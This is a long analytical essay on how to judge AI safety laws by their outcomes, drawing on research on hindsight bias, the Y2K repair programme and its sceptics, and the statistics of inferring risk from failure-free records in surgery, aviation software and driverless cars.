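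Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, attacks the practice of inferring the quality of a decision from its result. He was replying to Hershey and Baron, who had argued in 1992 that research had not shown judging by outcomes to be a bias. Lipshitz objected that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that because bad decisions cause bad results, a bad result must come from a bad decision. A bad result doesn't prove that the decision was bad, but it does make a bad decision more probable if bad decisions end badly more often than good ones. How much more probable depends on how often good decisions also end badly.

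Results can also be evidence of what a decision-maker knew. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer had stopped a car whose passenger matched a robber's description. The driver reached into his coat, and the officer shot him dead. The driver was unarmed. Most of the judges held that the jury should not consider that fact, because the officer had not known it when he fired. The dissenters replied that it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. They seem right, since an unarmed man is less likely to have moved as if drawing a gun.

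After an AI catastrophe, the developer might say that it had seen no warning signs. But it would have test results and logs that outsiders had not seen, and a strong reason to describe them favourably. Baron and Hershey accept that judging by results makes more sense when the decider knew much more than the judge, especially if the decider has a motive to deceive. A legislature that held public hearings has less to hide, so a catastrophe would be weaker evidence of carelessness by the legislature than by the developer.

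According to *Hindsight Evidence*, a result counts against the person who made an estimate only if it suggests that the estimate was wrong and the error suggests that the estimate was unreasonable. Suppose a legislature relies on the best experts of the time, who put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and one happens two years later. The catastrophe suggests that the estimate was too low, because it would have been much more likely if the risk was higher. But the error is little evidence that the estimate was unreasonable, since a careful legislature would have made the same mistake. The public should raise its estimate of the danger a good deal without thinking much worse of the legislators.

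No result can settle a disagreement about values. Two people who agree that a rule reduces the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point may still disagree about whether that is worth delaying useful products. A catastrophe would make the risk more vivid, but it would not show which of them was right.

Results deserve much more weight when they are repeated. Suppose a rule halves a 1% annual chance of failure at each of 1,000 dams that fail independently. Over ten years, inspectors would count about 50 failures instead of the 100 expected without the rule, and chance could hardly explain the difference. An official who still judged the rule only by the original estimate would be making a bad mistake. But if a rule halves a single worldwide risk of 1% a year, the expected number of catastrophes over ten years falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and no one can detect that difference by counting.

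| Situation | Weight of the result in judging the original decision | Weight of the result in deciding what to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody knew the exact odds | None | None |
| The decider knew things that the reviewer does not | Some, and more if the decider had reason to mislead | Some |
| Nobody knew the odds, and the event is rare | Little | Little after quiet, much more after a catastrophe |
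| Many similar cases come under the same rule | Little for the first decision | A great deal |

Separating the two kinds of judgement in the last two columns resolves much of the disagreement. A legislature can be right to pass a law even if a later legislature is right to repeal it.

### Officials who mark their own work

A more political objection is that an ex ante standard makes it harder to hold officials accountable. If only the original estimate counts, an official can defend any failure by saying that the risk looked small at the time, and any waste by saying that it looked large. By that standard, NASA's managers were right to launch Challenger, because they had estimated that the risk was small.

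Defenders of this view can reply that officials should be judged by what they could have known, not by what they believed. NASA's managers had their engineers' much higher estimate of the risk and the record of other rockets, so by that test their own estimate was unreasonable before anybody died. This is a good reply in principle, but someone outside the organisation has to find out what the officials could have known, and people rarely look until something goes wrong. Baron and Hershey note that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well, and the Rogers Commission started only after the accident.

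Punishing people for bad results can make them too cautious. Kamin and Rachlinski argue that if courts judge harshly in hindsight, companies will spend more on precautions than the risk justifies. Someone worried about AI might welcome that, particularly if companies would otherwise spend too little. But regulators also have reason to be too strict if they expect blame for any disaster and none for useful products that never appeared. Regular reviews seem a better remedy. If reviewers examined the estimates behind a sample of disaster-free policies every few years, officials could no longer count on a clean record to protect them.

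### What to write down when a law passes

A reviewer of an AI law would have to reconstruct what people knew on the day it passed, and the evidence on hindsight suggests that this is very hard to do from memory. It also suggests that a warning to be fair is not enough. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they learn about the accident. Nobody could keep a reviewer ignorant of an AI catastrophe, but a legislature can get much the same protection by writing down its reasoning before anybody knows the result. The record should include:

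- the range of harm the law aims to prevent, since a threshold of $1 billion does not distinguish a loss of that size from one of $1 trillion;
- the annual risk without the law, as a range, with the names of the people who estimated it and any who disagreed;
- how much the law should reduce that risk beyond what developers already do, and by what steps;
- the expected cost, including products that companies delay or never release;
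- the level of risk below which the law would not be worth its cost;
- the observations that would change these figures, and the date on which someone will check them.

The third item would matter a great deal for California's SB 53, because the major developers already had safety frameworks when it passed. If the law reduced a 1% annual risk of a $1 trillion loss by a twentieth rather than a half, its expected benefit would be $500 million a year. The law may well cost less than that, since it mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents.

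Legislators could still invent risk estimates to justify a law they had already decided to pass, just as some students may have adjusted the chance of a flood to fit their verdict. It would help to collect the estimates before anyone drafts the bill, from people who don't know what it will require, and to publish the lowest and highest along with the average. A reviewer could then see whether the law made sense only on the highest estimate.

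Someone reviewing the $1 billion rule after ten years without a catastrophe can learn almost nothing from that record, but should still consider the other results that have arrived each year. Accountants can measure what the rule cost. If it cost $6 billion a year, it was not worth it even on the legislature's own estimate of the benefit. Inspectors can check whether companies complied, and testers can check whether the required precautions work on current models. If companies ignored the rule, or the precautions fail every test, the claim that the rule halved the risk is no longer believable, despite the clean record.

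If a catastrophe happened in the third year instead, the reviewer should use the file from the day the law passed to write a verdict on the original decision before turning to the inquiry's findings. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which people showed less outcome bias when the researchers drew attention to the deciders' intentions before asking for a rating. The reviewer would then use the findings to decide separately what to do next. If the law did not cover the cause, legislators should probably extend it. If developers followed the law exactly and its precautions failed, legislators should lower their estimate of how much it reduces the risk. In either case, the law could still have been a good bet on the day it passed.

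## What would have happened without precautions: the evidence from Y2K

Anyone who credits a precaution with preventing harm needs some idea of what would have happened without it. Chemists could calculate this for the ozone layer, but for most precautions nobody can. The Y2K repairs are a better case to learn from than most, because engineers could make a computer fail early by setting its clock forward, and because some countries and companies did much less than others, so people could compare the results afterwards.

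The evidence supports the claim that some of the repairs were essential, but not that the whole programme was worth the hundreds of billions of dollars it cost. A good part of that money was probably wasted. The comparison that makes Y2K informative hardly works for AI, because people use the same few models almost everywhere and no country has had a catastrophe.

### A fault in two digits

Programmers in the 1960s saved memory, which was expensive, by recording only the last two digits of a year. American standards published in 1968 and 1971 allowed this, and programmers kept doing it after memory was no longer scarce. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, explains the fault with the example of someone born in 1950. In 1999 a program that subtracted 50 from 99 got the right age, 49. In 2000 it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. It might then keep running as normal, fill its records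 with wrong numbers or stop working, and it was nearly impossible to predict which. The computer scientist Robert Bemer published a warning in 1971, but the problem attracted wide attention only a few years before 2000.

Programs that dealt with future dates failed before 2000. An insurer sent out renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900, and one in ten of Visa's card machines couldn't handle cards that expired after 1999. Both examples come from a lecture, quoted in the online post *Y2K*, by Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led teams of consultants on the problem. In December 1999, card machines across Britain began rejecting valid cards because the machines checked dates four working days ahead, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

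The best-known story, about a shop's computer that rejected tinned meat, has two versions. Thomas's lecture dates it to the late 1980s and says the tins seemed nearly 90 years old. *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), the UK Government's official review, dates it to 1996 and says they seemed 96 years out of date. Stories whose details vary like this are weak evidence.

Tests were much better evidence, because an engineer could set a machine's clock forward and see what it did. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants to 31 December 1999. The security system let nobody in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. The next year a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. The Ministry of Defence found that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired back at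 an attacker.

Setting an unrepaired system's clock forward to 2000 shows how that system would have behaved. It doesn't show how quickly engineers could have fixed the fault on the day, or what would have happened if thousands of systems had failed together. People feared that failures would spread through power grids, telephone networks and banks, and nobody could test for that by changing a clock.

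### What people spent

Engineers could expand a program's dates to four digits, or give it a rule such as reading the years 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050. If the fault was in a chip, the owner had to replace the hardware.

Nobody knows the total cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites several estimates. The Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government. The research company Gartner put it at $150 billion to $225 billion. International Data Corporation, another research company, estimated $134 billion for the United States and $320 billion worldwide. A *Newsweek* journalist estimated $500 billion worldwide.

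According to the British review, the Ministry of Defence identified over 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical, and reported that 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work. The work cost about £150 million. The Inland Revenue, the tax authority, spent £30 million and thought a failure of its systems could have cost up to ten times as much. The government also set up a company, Action 2000, to persuade small firms to act. In March 1998 about a quarter of British businesses had done nothing. By October 1999, 86% of small and medium-sized firms had finished their preparations or were on course to.

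### What failed

Hundreds of computers went wrong on and after 1 January 2000, but the Senate committee concluded that none of the failures caused serious disruption. Medicare payments worth $50 million arrived a day late. In Delaware 800 slot machines shut down, and an English registry office recorded newborns as born in 1900. According to Thomas, a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years.

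A few cases were more worrying. A fault at a nuclear plant in Ukraine cut power generation by 45%, and 8,900 people in Russia's far east lost their heating when a boiler pump failed. The committee had not verified each incident and could not be sure the date had caused it. Thomas counts 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, while the committee's list for the United States includes only minor faults at seven nuclear plants, none in a safety system.

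Some of the failures came from the repairs themselves, so they count against what the programme achieved. The Pentagon could not process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, which Thomas blames on a botched Y2K fix. In Manatee County, Florida, attempted fixes delayed 20,000 utility bills by a month. The telephone company Ameritech had to reprint part of the Milwaukee directory because its updated software had filled the government listings with errors.

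### How opinion turned

Less than a week into 2000, people were claiming that the Y2K bug had never existed and that consultants had invented it to make money. Rankin (2000) mentions these claims in *Rankin On Thursday*, a New Zealand column dated 6 January.

John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, had opposed most of the Y2K spending before the date, and he found the later criticism of it somewhat irritating. *An echo of Y2K* (Quiggin 2009) recalls that people who doubted global warming mostly went along with the Y2K effort until the new year came quietly, then began to cite it as proof that experts exaggerate. The Institute of Public Affairs, an Australian think tank, started doing so on 15 January 2000. These critics had learned only that nothing much happened, which makes them an almost exact case of the preparedness paradox.

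Governments drew the opposite conclusion. In February the Senate committee declared that the level of effort had been justified. In November Margaret Beckett, the minister in charge of British preparations, told the House of Commons that the bug had left Britain almost untouched, and added, "That did not happen by accident" (Hansard 2000). The committee and the minister were judging work that they had overseen or directed. Quiggin has a stake too, since he had publicly predicted that little would happen. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the date change, he observes that hardly anybody has changed their mind.

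### The countries that did little

The sceptics' best argument is a natural experiment, a comparison between groups formed by circumstances rather than by a researcher. In *Mini Y2K on the way*, Quiggin (2005) argues that the risks must have been overstated, because countries where people did almost nothing were unaffected. In an academic article from the same year, *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) calls most of the spending unproductive or at least misdirected.

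Quiggin also deserves credit for predicting in advance, along with a few others, that even unprepared schools, businesses and countries would be fine. In 1999 most experts expected dire results outside the English-speaking world. Governments advised travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia and withdrew some embassy staff. A quiet new year in Italy was much more probable on Quiggin's view than on the official one, so it should have made people more confident in his view.

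The facts about the low spenders are less tidy than the argument suggests, however.

| Group | Did it prepare little? | Did it escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | It spent less per head than the United States, according to most analysts | No serious disruption, but a court in Bari erased its 1999 data, courthouse systems failed in Naples and Venice, and 20 small towns reported problems |
| Russia | It also spent less per head | No disaster, but telephone switches failed in two areas and thousands of people lost heating |
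| South Korea | Uncertain | An apartment building lost heat and hot water, hospital equipment failed, and a court issued summonses dated 1900 |
| Small firms | Most British ones did prepare | About 5% of British private firms had computer failures, and over 15% of small French firms had faults in finance, staff or production systems |

The evidence is weakest for South Korea. The Conversation includes it among the countries that people say did little, but gives no figure for its spending, and the Senate committee's examples of lower spenders are Italy, Spain and Russia. There is good evidence that Italy and Russia spent less, but not that they did almost nothing. All of these groups were affected, but none had a disaster, which is the most important part of Quiggin's claim.

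Counting failures by country wouldn't improve the comparison. The committee's list has 24 entries for Japan, six for Italy and three for Germany, which probably reflects how carefully people kept records. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international coordination centre, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

Much smaller comparisons are more informative, because they involve people who had the same product with and without the repair. Merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland could not open its accounts because it had skipped the upgrades to its accounting program. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, warned other countries about faulty equipment, and several that ignored the warning had failures. These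 cases are good evidence that the fault was real and that the fixes worked. They also suggest that a small firm that did nothing would usually have had brief problems rather than gone bankrupt. Quiggin's advice that most organisations should "fix on failure" therefore looks sensible for such firms.

### Why the unprepared fared so well

Defenders of the programme say that everyone else's work protected the low spenders. When a software company corrected a product, all its customers could use the correction, including those who had spent nothing on Y2K. Repairs also became much cheaper. According to Thomas, fixing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead it fell to a few pennies, because better tools automated most of the work.

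Governments and companies also helped. BT, the British telephone company, saved its counterparts abroad a great deal of time by telling them which equipment needed attention. Britain gave £10 million to a World Bank programme on Y2K, and the Met Office spent over £1 million replacing other countries' weather equipment. Multinationals repaired their foreign sites and pressed their host countries to do the same.

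Suppose that without any Y2K repairs, 30 in every 100 firms would have had a serious failure. Half the firms pay for repairs, and because their suppliers then correct the products that everybody uses, failures fall to 2 in 100 among the firms that paid and 4 in 100 among the rest. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the repairs prevented 2 failures per 100 firms, when they really prevented 28 per 100 in the first group and 26 per 100 in the second. Economists call such effects on outsiders spillovers. When they are large, comparing people who took a precaution with people who didn't will badly understate what the precaution achieved.

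Suppliers' corrections may have protected customers who had paid nobody to check their systems. That is a good reply to the claim that the danger was imaginary, but it does little to justify everything spent on Y2K repairs, since many of the customers who did pay could then have saved their money. Such spillovers are a much stronger argument for repairing shared products than for having every office hire a consultant. They also could not protect software that an organisation had written for itself, as many banks and government departments had. Small firms mostly bought their software, so their good luck is weak evidence of what would have happened to a bank that left its systems unrepaired.

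Countries that spent little on Y2K probably also depended less on computers. The United States had about a quarter of the world's computer assets but accounted for 42% of the spending, on International Data Corporation's figures, or roughly twice as much per computer as the rest of the world. Having fewer computers therefore explains only part of the difference in spending. The committee also says that American systems were more complex and interconnected than most, and that Americans started before the cheap tools existed. Both points are plausible, though the higher cost of starting early doesn't show that the extra money was well spent.

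Many countries also prepared more than people assumed, though they did it late. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on Y2K in December 1998, and John Koskinen, who led the American effort, thought that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there". Over 170 came to the second meeting the following June, and nearly all had begun serious national programmes. Some organisations set their clocks back, which postponed the fault. Others had no time for repairs, so they switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty to deal with failures as they happened, which is close to what Quiggin recommended. Defenders of the programme who say these measures explain the quiet new year in poorly prepared countries are conceding that a much cheaper method worked there.

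The last reply is that many failures went unreported. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, told the Senate that many people abroad "were simply embarrassed about their Y2K problems and didn't talk about it" (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). He is surely right that companies had no reason to publicise their faults. But a country can't hide a week without electricity the way a company can hide a corrupted payroll. The low spenders might have had several times as many small problems as we know about, but underreporting can't explain the absence of large ones.

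### Essential repairs and an expensive programme

For some systems, we have about the best evidence we could expect that repairs were essential. Engineers saw the Swedish reactor's computers shut it down and found the fault in the Rapier missiles before anyone needed them. Quiggin has complained that the reports of failed tests were only anecdotes, and the Ministry of Defence did have an interest in justifying its £150 million. But a missile that wouldn't fire in 2000 had a serious fault, even if similar claims about other equipment were exaggerated. In his later essay, Quiggin accepts that large organisations whose critical systems needed the right date had a big problem and dealt with it successfully.

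By the Inland Revenue's figures, spending £30 million to avoid a loss of up to £300 million was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that loss by more than about ten percentage points. An old tax system that handled dates wrongly would very probably have failed, so the repair looks worthwhile even if the department exaggerated the loss by a factor of two or three.

Nobody has done the equivalent calculation for the whole programme. The Commerce Department's $100 billion was roughly 1% of American output in 1999, so the spending paid for itself if it prevented losses of about that size. It might have, if the feared cascade was a real possibility. But that would show only that the money was well spent on average, and the dispute is mostly about the marginal spending. Quiggin sat on the board of a government organisation that mainly produced reports and had no date-critical systems, yet official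 advice still included checking its microwave ovens. Thomas, a firm defender of the programme, agrees that some suppliers forced customers into needless upgrades and refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock.

The strongest sign of waste is the drop in the expected failure rate of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 reduced that forecast to 0.001%. Most of the money spent replacing chips because of the first estimate was wasted, but the testing was worth its cost because it showed that the danger was small.

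Some of the Y2K spending had benefits other than protection. The Commerce Department thought that part of it went on software and equipment that companies would have bought anyway a few years later. One region of the British customs service found during its checks that it could do without almost 60% of its local administrative systems. These benefits reduce the waste, but they would have been the same if the bug had been harmless, so they are not evidence that the programme prevented anything.

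The Senate committee and Quiggin are also answering different questions. The committee judged the spending on what witnesses told it in 1998 and early 1999, when "the risks and consequences of inaction were too dire to justify a lesser effort". Quiggin judges it in retrospect. Both could be right. But a defence based on what was known at the time has to account for the fact that some well-placed people were calm. Australia spent about $12 billion despite advice its Treasury gave before the date, quoted in the Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers, and that firms had time to plan around faults whose date they knew exactly.

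An inexpensive survey in January 2000 could have settled much of this by asking several thousand firms what they had spent and what had failed. In Britain, about 14% of small and medium-sized firms were not on course to be ready in October 1999, and about 5% of private firms had failures afterwards. Even if the two figures described the same firms, they wouldn't show whether preparation helped. Over a third of the unprepared firms would have had failures if every failure happened at an unprepared firm, but only one in twenty if preparation made no difference. Quiggin complains that almost nobody did serious research on the costs and benefits. This is his most damaging criticism, since it applies to the programme's defenders as much as to its critics.

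### Who the low spenders are in AI

Sceptics about AI regulation could make the same kind of comparison that Quiggin made with Italy for Y2K. They could point to a place without a frontier AI law, or to a developer that the laws don't cover. In 2026, for example, California's law was in force from January, while New York's does not take effect until January 2027. The two states define catastrophe the same way, and neither had one. By Quiggin's reasoning, California's law was unnecessary because New York was fine without one in force.

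The argument fails because New Yorkers and Californians used the same models. A few companies make the most capable AI and sell it everywhere, usually in one version. If California's law made a company test a model more carefully before release, people in New York and Japan benefited too. A safety framework that a company publishes to satisfy California is public everywhere, and the company probably follows the practices it describes outside California as well. With Y2K, those who spent little received some of the protection that others had paid for. With AI, a state without the law receives nearly all of the protection, so the two states would have had the same record whether the law halved the risk or did nothing.

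New York's own law won't improve the comparison much next year. It mostly covers developers that already have to comply in California, so their conduct should change very little on 1 January.

Harm from AI also crosses borders more easily than harm from the Y2K date fault did. An unrepaired computer mostly hurt its owner and the owner's customers. But if someone used a model from an unregulated developer to attack a hospital in California, the damage would count against California's law in a naive comparison with unregulated states.

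Comparing developers rather than places avoids some of this, because a company outside the rules might behave differently. But such companies, like the open-weight developers that sceptics cite, have tended to make weaker models, so they resemble the countries that had fewer computers to go wrong before Y2K. Places also differ in how much they depend on AI. Loeb notes that AI is becoming part of finance, telecommunications and the oil and gas industry, much as computers had by the 1990s. A country whose banks and power companies hardly use AI could be safe for that reason alone.

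Even a perfect comparison would provide little evidence at present, because there have been no catastrophes to compare. Suppose two completely separate markets each have a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, and a law halves the risk in one of them. The probability of three years without a catastrophe in either market is about 96%, compared with about 94% if the law did nothing. Y2K was different because it produced hundreds of small failures of the same kind as the feared large ones, all within a few weeks of a known date.

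The online post that quotes Thomas expresses hope that AI will turn out like Y2K, and argues that the decisive reason for Y2K's success was that engineers could easily test what would happen without repairs. That seems right about Y2K, but AI mostly lacks such tests. Developers can learn something useful by removing a model's safeguards in a closed test, but they have no equivalent of setting the clock to 2000. The Y2K bug was also the same for everybody and never adapted, so repaired programs stayed repaired, whereas people who want to misuse a model will look for ways around its safeguards.

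### What a usable comparison would need

A comparison that could show whether AI rules or safeguards work would need several things that nobody has yet:

- groups that use equally capable models under really different safeguards, so that the rule in one group doesn't protect the other;
- a measure of how much each group uses AI and for what, to separate safety from lack of exposure;
- an outcome common enough to count, such as confirmed break-ins by AI agents, with one definition and an equal effort to detect it in every group;
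- figures from before the rule as well as after it, in case the groups already differed;
- a record of which safeguards each company adopted because of the rule, and which it already had or copied from others.

Y2K researchers would have been best placed on the third item, but embarrassed governments still reported nothing. California now requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a jurisdiction without a reporting law will seem to have fewer incidents because nobody has to report them. For a fair comparison, places with no other rules would need the same reporting duty.

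Studying one product with and without one safeguard, as the CyberCash merchants suggest, is probably a better place to start than comparing countries. Anthropic's paired models almost allow this, since the public gets a version with filters and approved organisations get one with fewer. But the company chooses those organisations because it trusts them, so a low rate of misuse among them would show that it chose well, not that the filters are unnecessary. Researchers could also compare models trained just above the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law with models just below it. But developers can choose to stay below the threshold, and those that do may have the most to hide.

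The cleanest way to test a precaution would be to assign it at random. Suppose regulators want companies that use AI agents to have a person approve every payment or software change the agents make. There are thousands of such companies, far more than there are frontier developers, so regulators could apply the requirement to a random half of them for the first year and count security failures in both halves. That would measure one safeguard against common harms and would not reveal the risk of a catastrophe. It would still be a better evaluation than the Y2K precautions ever got, provided that regulators settled the design before the requirement took effect everywhere.

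## How long a clean record would have to be

A record with no failures can be informative if it is long enough, and doctors, engineers and car companies have all had to work out how long that is. A clean AI record would need to last about 73 years to separate a 5% annual risk of catastrophe from a 1% one, and about 600 years to show that a rule had cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. Both figures hold only if AI doesn't change in the meantime.

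### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation 100 times and no patient has died. If the risk of death were 1%, this would still happen 37% of the time, so the surgeon can't rule that risk out. If the risk were 5%, 100 patients in a row would survive less than 1% of the time. Statisticians usually set the upper bound on the risk at the level that would give a run like that a 5% chance.

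If the risk of death in each operation is p, the probability of no deaths in n operations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. After 100 operations without a death, it is about 3%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero or had not yet had a disaster themselves. They stated the rule for more than 30 cases, where the approximation is good. It gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. A limit of 3% means that any higher risk would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time.

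Five leading AI developers over three years make 15 developer-years without a catastrophe. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/15, or 20% a year, for each developer. The exact figure is 18%, because the rule is less accurate for small numbers. If each of the five had an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, at least one catastrophe would occur in 63% of years. Treating the record as three catastrophe-free years for the whole world gives the same 63%, so dividing it among developers adds no information about the overall annual risk.

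Dividing the record into individual uses of AI doesn't lower the bound on the annual risk either. People have used AI perhaps a billion times a day for three years, or about a trillion times in total, so the risk per use is below about three in a trillion. But at that rate there are about a third of a trillion uses a year, so the bound on the annual risk is again 63%. If the record starts in 2025, as seems fairer, it is only two years long and the bound is 78%.

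A single estimate, unlike an upper bound, requires a starting belief, even if that belief is meant to be neutral. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to three clean years, gives a 20% chance of a catastrophe in the fourth. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral starting point, gives 12.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about this disagreement and against using the upper bound as a cautious estimate. A legislature that took the upper bound of 63% as the annual risk of a $1 trillion loss could justify spending over $300 billion a year to halve it. The paper recommends being "candid rather than conservative", in effect, by starting from what one knows. For AI, that means the clean record can't replace an argument about the danger, because the estimate depends mostly on that argument.

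### Twenty to one

The rule of three tests one level of risk at a time, but people who disagree about AI regulation are comparing explanations for the clean record. A common but demanding standard for favoring one explanation over another is a likelihood ratio of 20, which would move someone from even odds to about 95% confidence.

With the invented figures from earlier, a clean year has a probability of 0.99 if the rules work and 0.95 if we have been lucky. Each clean year multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. Reaching a ratio of 20 therefore takes ln 20 / ln 1.042 ≈ 73 clean years. Because ln 20 is almost exactly 3, dividing 3 by the difference between the two annual risks gives a quick estimate.

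| Annual risks compared | What the comparison would settle | Clean years needed for 20 to 1 | Chance of a record that long if the lower risk is the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 0.1% | Luck or unnecessary rules | 60 | 94% |
| 5% and 1% | Luck or effective rules | 73 | 48% |
| 1% and 0.1% | Effective or unnecessary rules | 331 | 72% |
| 1% and 0.5% | Whether a rule halved a 1% risk | about 600 | 5% |

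As the last column shows, if the rules work and leave an annual risk of 1%, a catastrophe will more likely than not interrupt the record before it reaches 73 years. If a rule cut the risk to 0.5%, the chance of going 600 years without a catastrophe would be only 5%, so even a rule that did exactly what its supporters claimed would almost never be proven this way. Lowering the standard to 3 to 1 would help, but separating luck from effective rules would still take 27 years.

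### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Engineers ran into this limit when they began using software to control aircraft. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

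Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer with no prior beliefs about its reliability should give it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. By the same formula, after three years without an AI catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one would be 75% for the next year, 50% for the next three years and 23% for the next ten.

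They admitted that complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also considered an observer who has beliefs about the program before the test. In one of their examples, the observer concludes after 1,000 hours without failure that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points.

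Other evidence has limits too. A company can point to its record with earlier products, but if a method has succeeded five times out of five, an observer who began with no opinion should give it a 6/7 chance of succeeding again, which is far too low for an airliner. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Finding and fixing faults improves reliability quickly at first and then more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear earliest. In one command and control system, engineers increased testing almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures increased less than fourfold.

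The aviation guidelines of the time set no number for software errors and asked for good practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini thought insufficient. British nuclear guidance did not let designers assume that safety software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so those who needed better had to add separate protection. The nuclear approach seems more useful for AI. An electricity company that can't find out how often a model would make a disastrous mistake can still make sure that no single mistake by the model could shut down the grid.

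Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that their basic message was still valid after twenty years. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt then became whether the tests could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

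### Starting with some evidence

Manufacturers have some evidence about the safety of an airliner or a car before they sell it. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that evidence with a record of failure-free operation, without claiming more knowledge than the assessor has. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and people often choose a convenient curve that they couldn't defend. With the conservative method, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% sure that this system meets its safety goal", and then uses the set of beliefs compatible with that statement that gives the least reassuring answer.

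*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to driverless cars. The goal was a car 100 times less deadly than a human driver, and the assessor had to become 95% confident that the car was at least no deadlier than a human driver. If the assessor starts out 90% sure that the car meets the goal, the least reassuring case puts the remaining 10% on a car just barely deadlier than a human, because a clean record takes longest to rule out such a car. Raising confidence from 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 19/9, or about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who started only 10% sure would need a ratio of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

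Suppose an AI regulator is 90% sure that safeguards keep the annual risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, and believes the risk is otherwise 1%. By Bayes' rule, it would take 83 years without a catastrophe to make the regulator 95% sure that the risk is 0.1%. Three such years would raise its confidence from 90% to 90.2%.

The method also requires a justification for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor could base it on how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be safe after long use. They also suggest relying on a simple backup, such as a device that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. Frontier AI has no long history of similar systems that passed similar checks. Some uses allow a simple backup, such as a bank's cap on the payments an agent makes, but no equivalent device stops someone from using what a model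 taught them about a weapon.

### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a driverless fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with some deaths along the way, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

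But Kalra and Paddock also found that testing for more common events takes far less driving. If there were no failures, 3.9 million miles would be enough for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

Their timescales were long because they assumed a small fleet. The software engineer Derek Jones made this objection in a mailing-list post, and called their similar 400-year figure "just silly". Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the same 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Fleets have since grown quickly. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reports mileage for its five cities that adds up to 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. At its rate of over 4 million miles a week, it passed 275 million in early July.

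Waymo's miles were not free of deaths, so they were not the demonstration Kalra and Paddock described. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another driver, who fled. Blaming Waymo would be unreasonable, but the death still counts in a comparison with the human death rate, which also includes deaths that weren't the driver's fault. At the human rate there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles, and the difference between three deaths and one or two is too small to learn much from.

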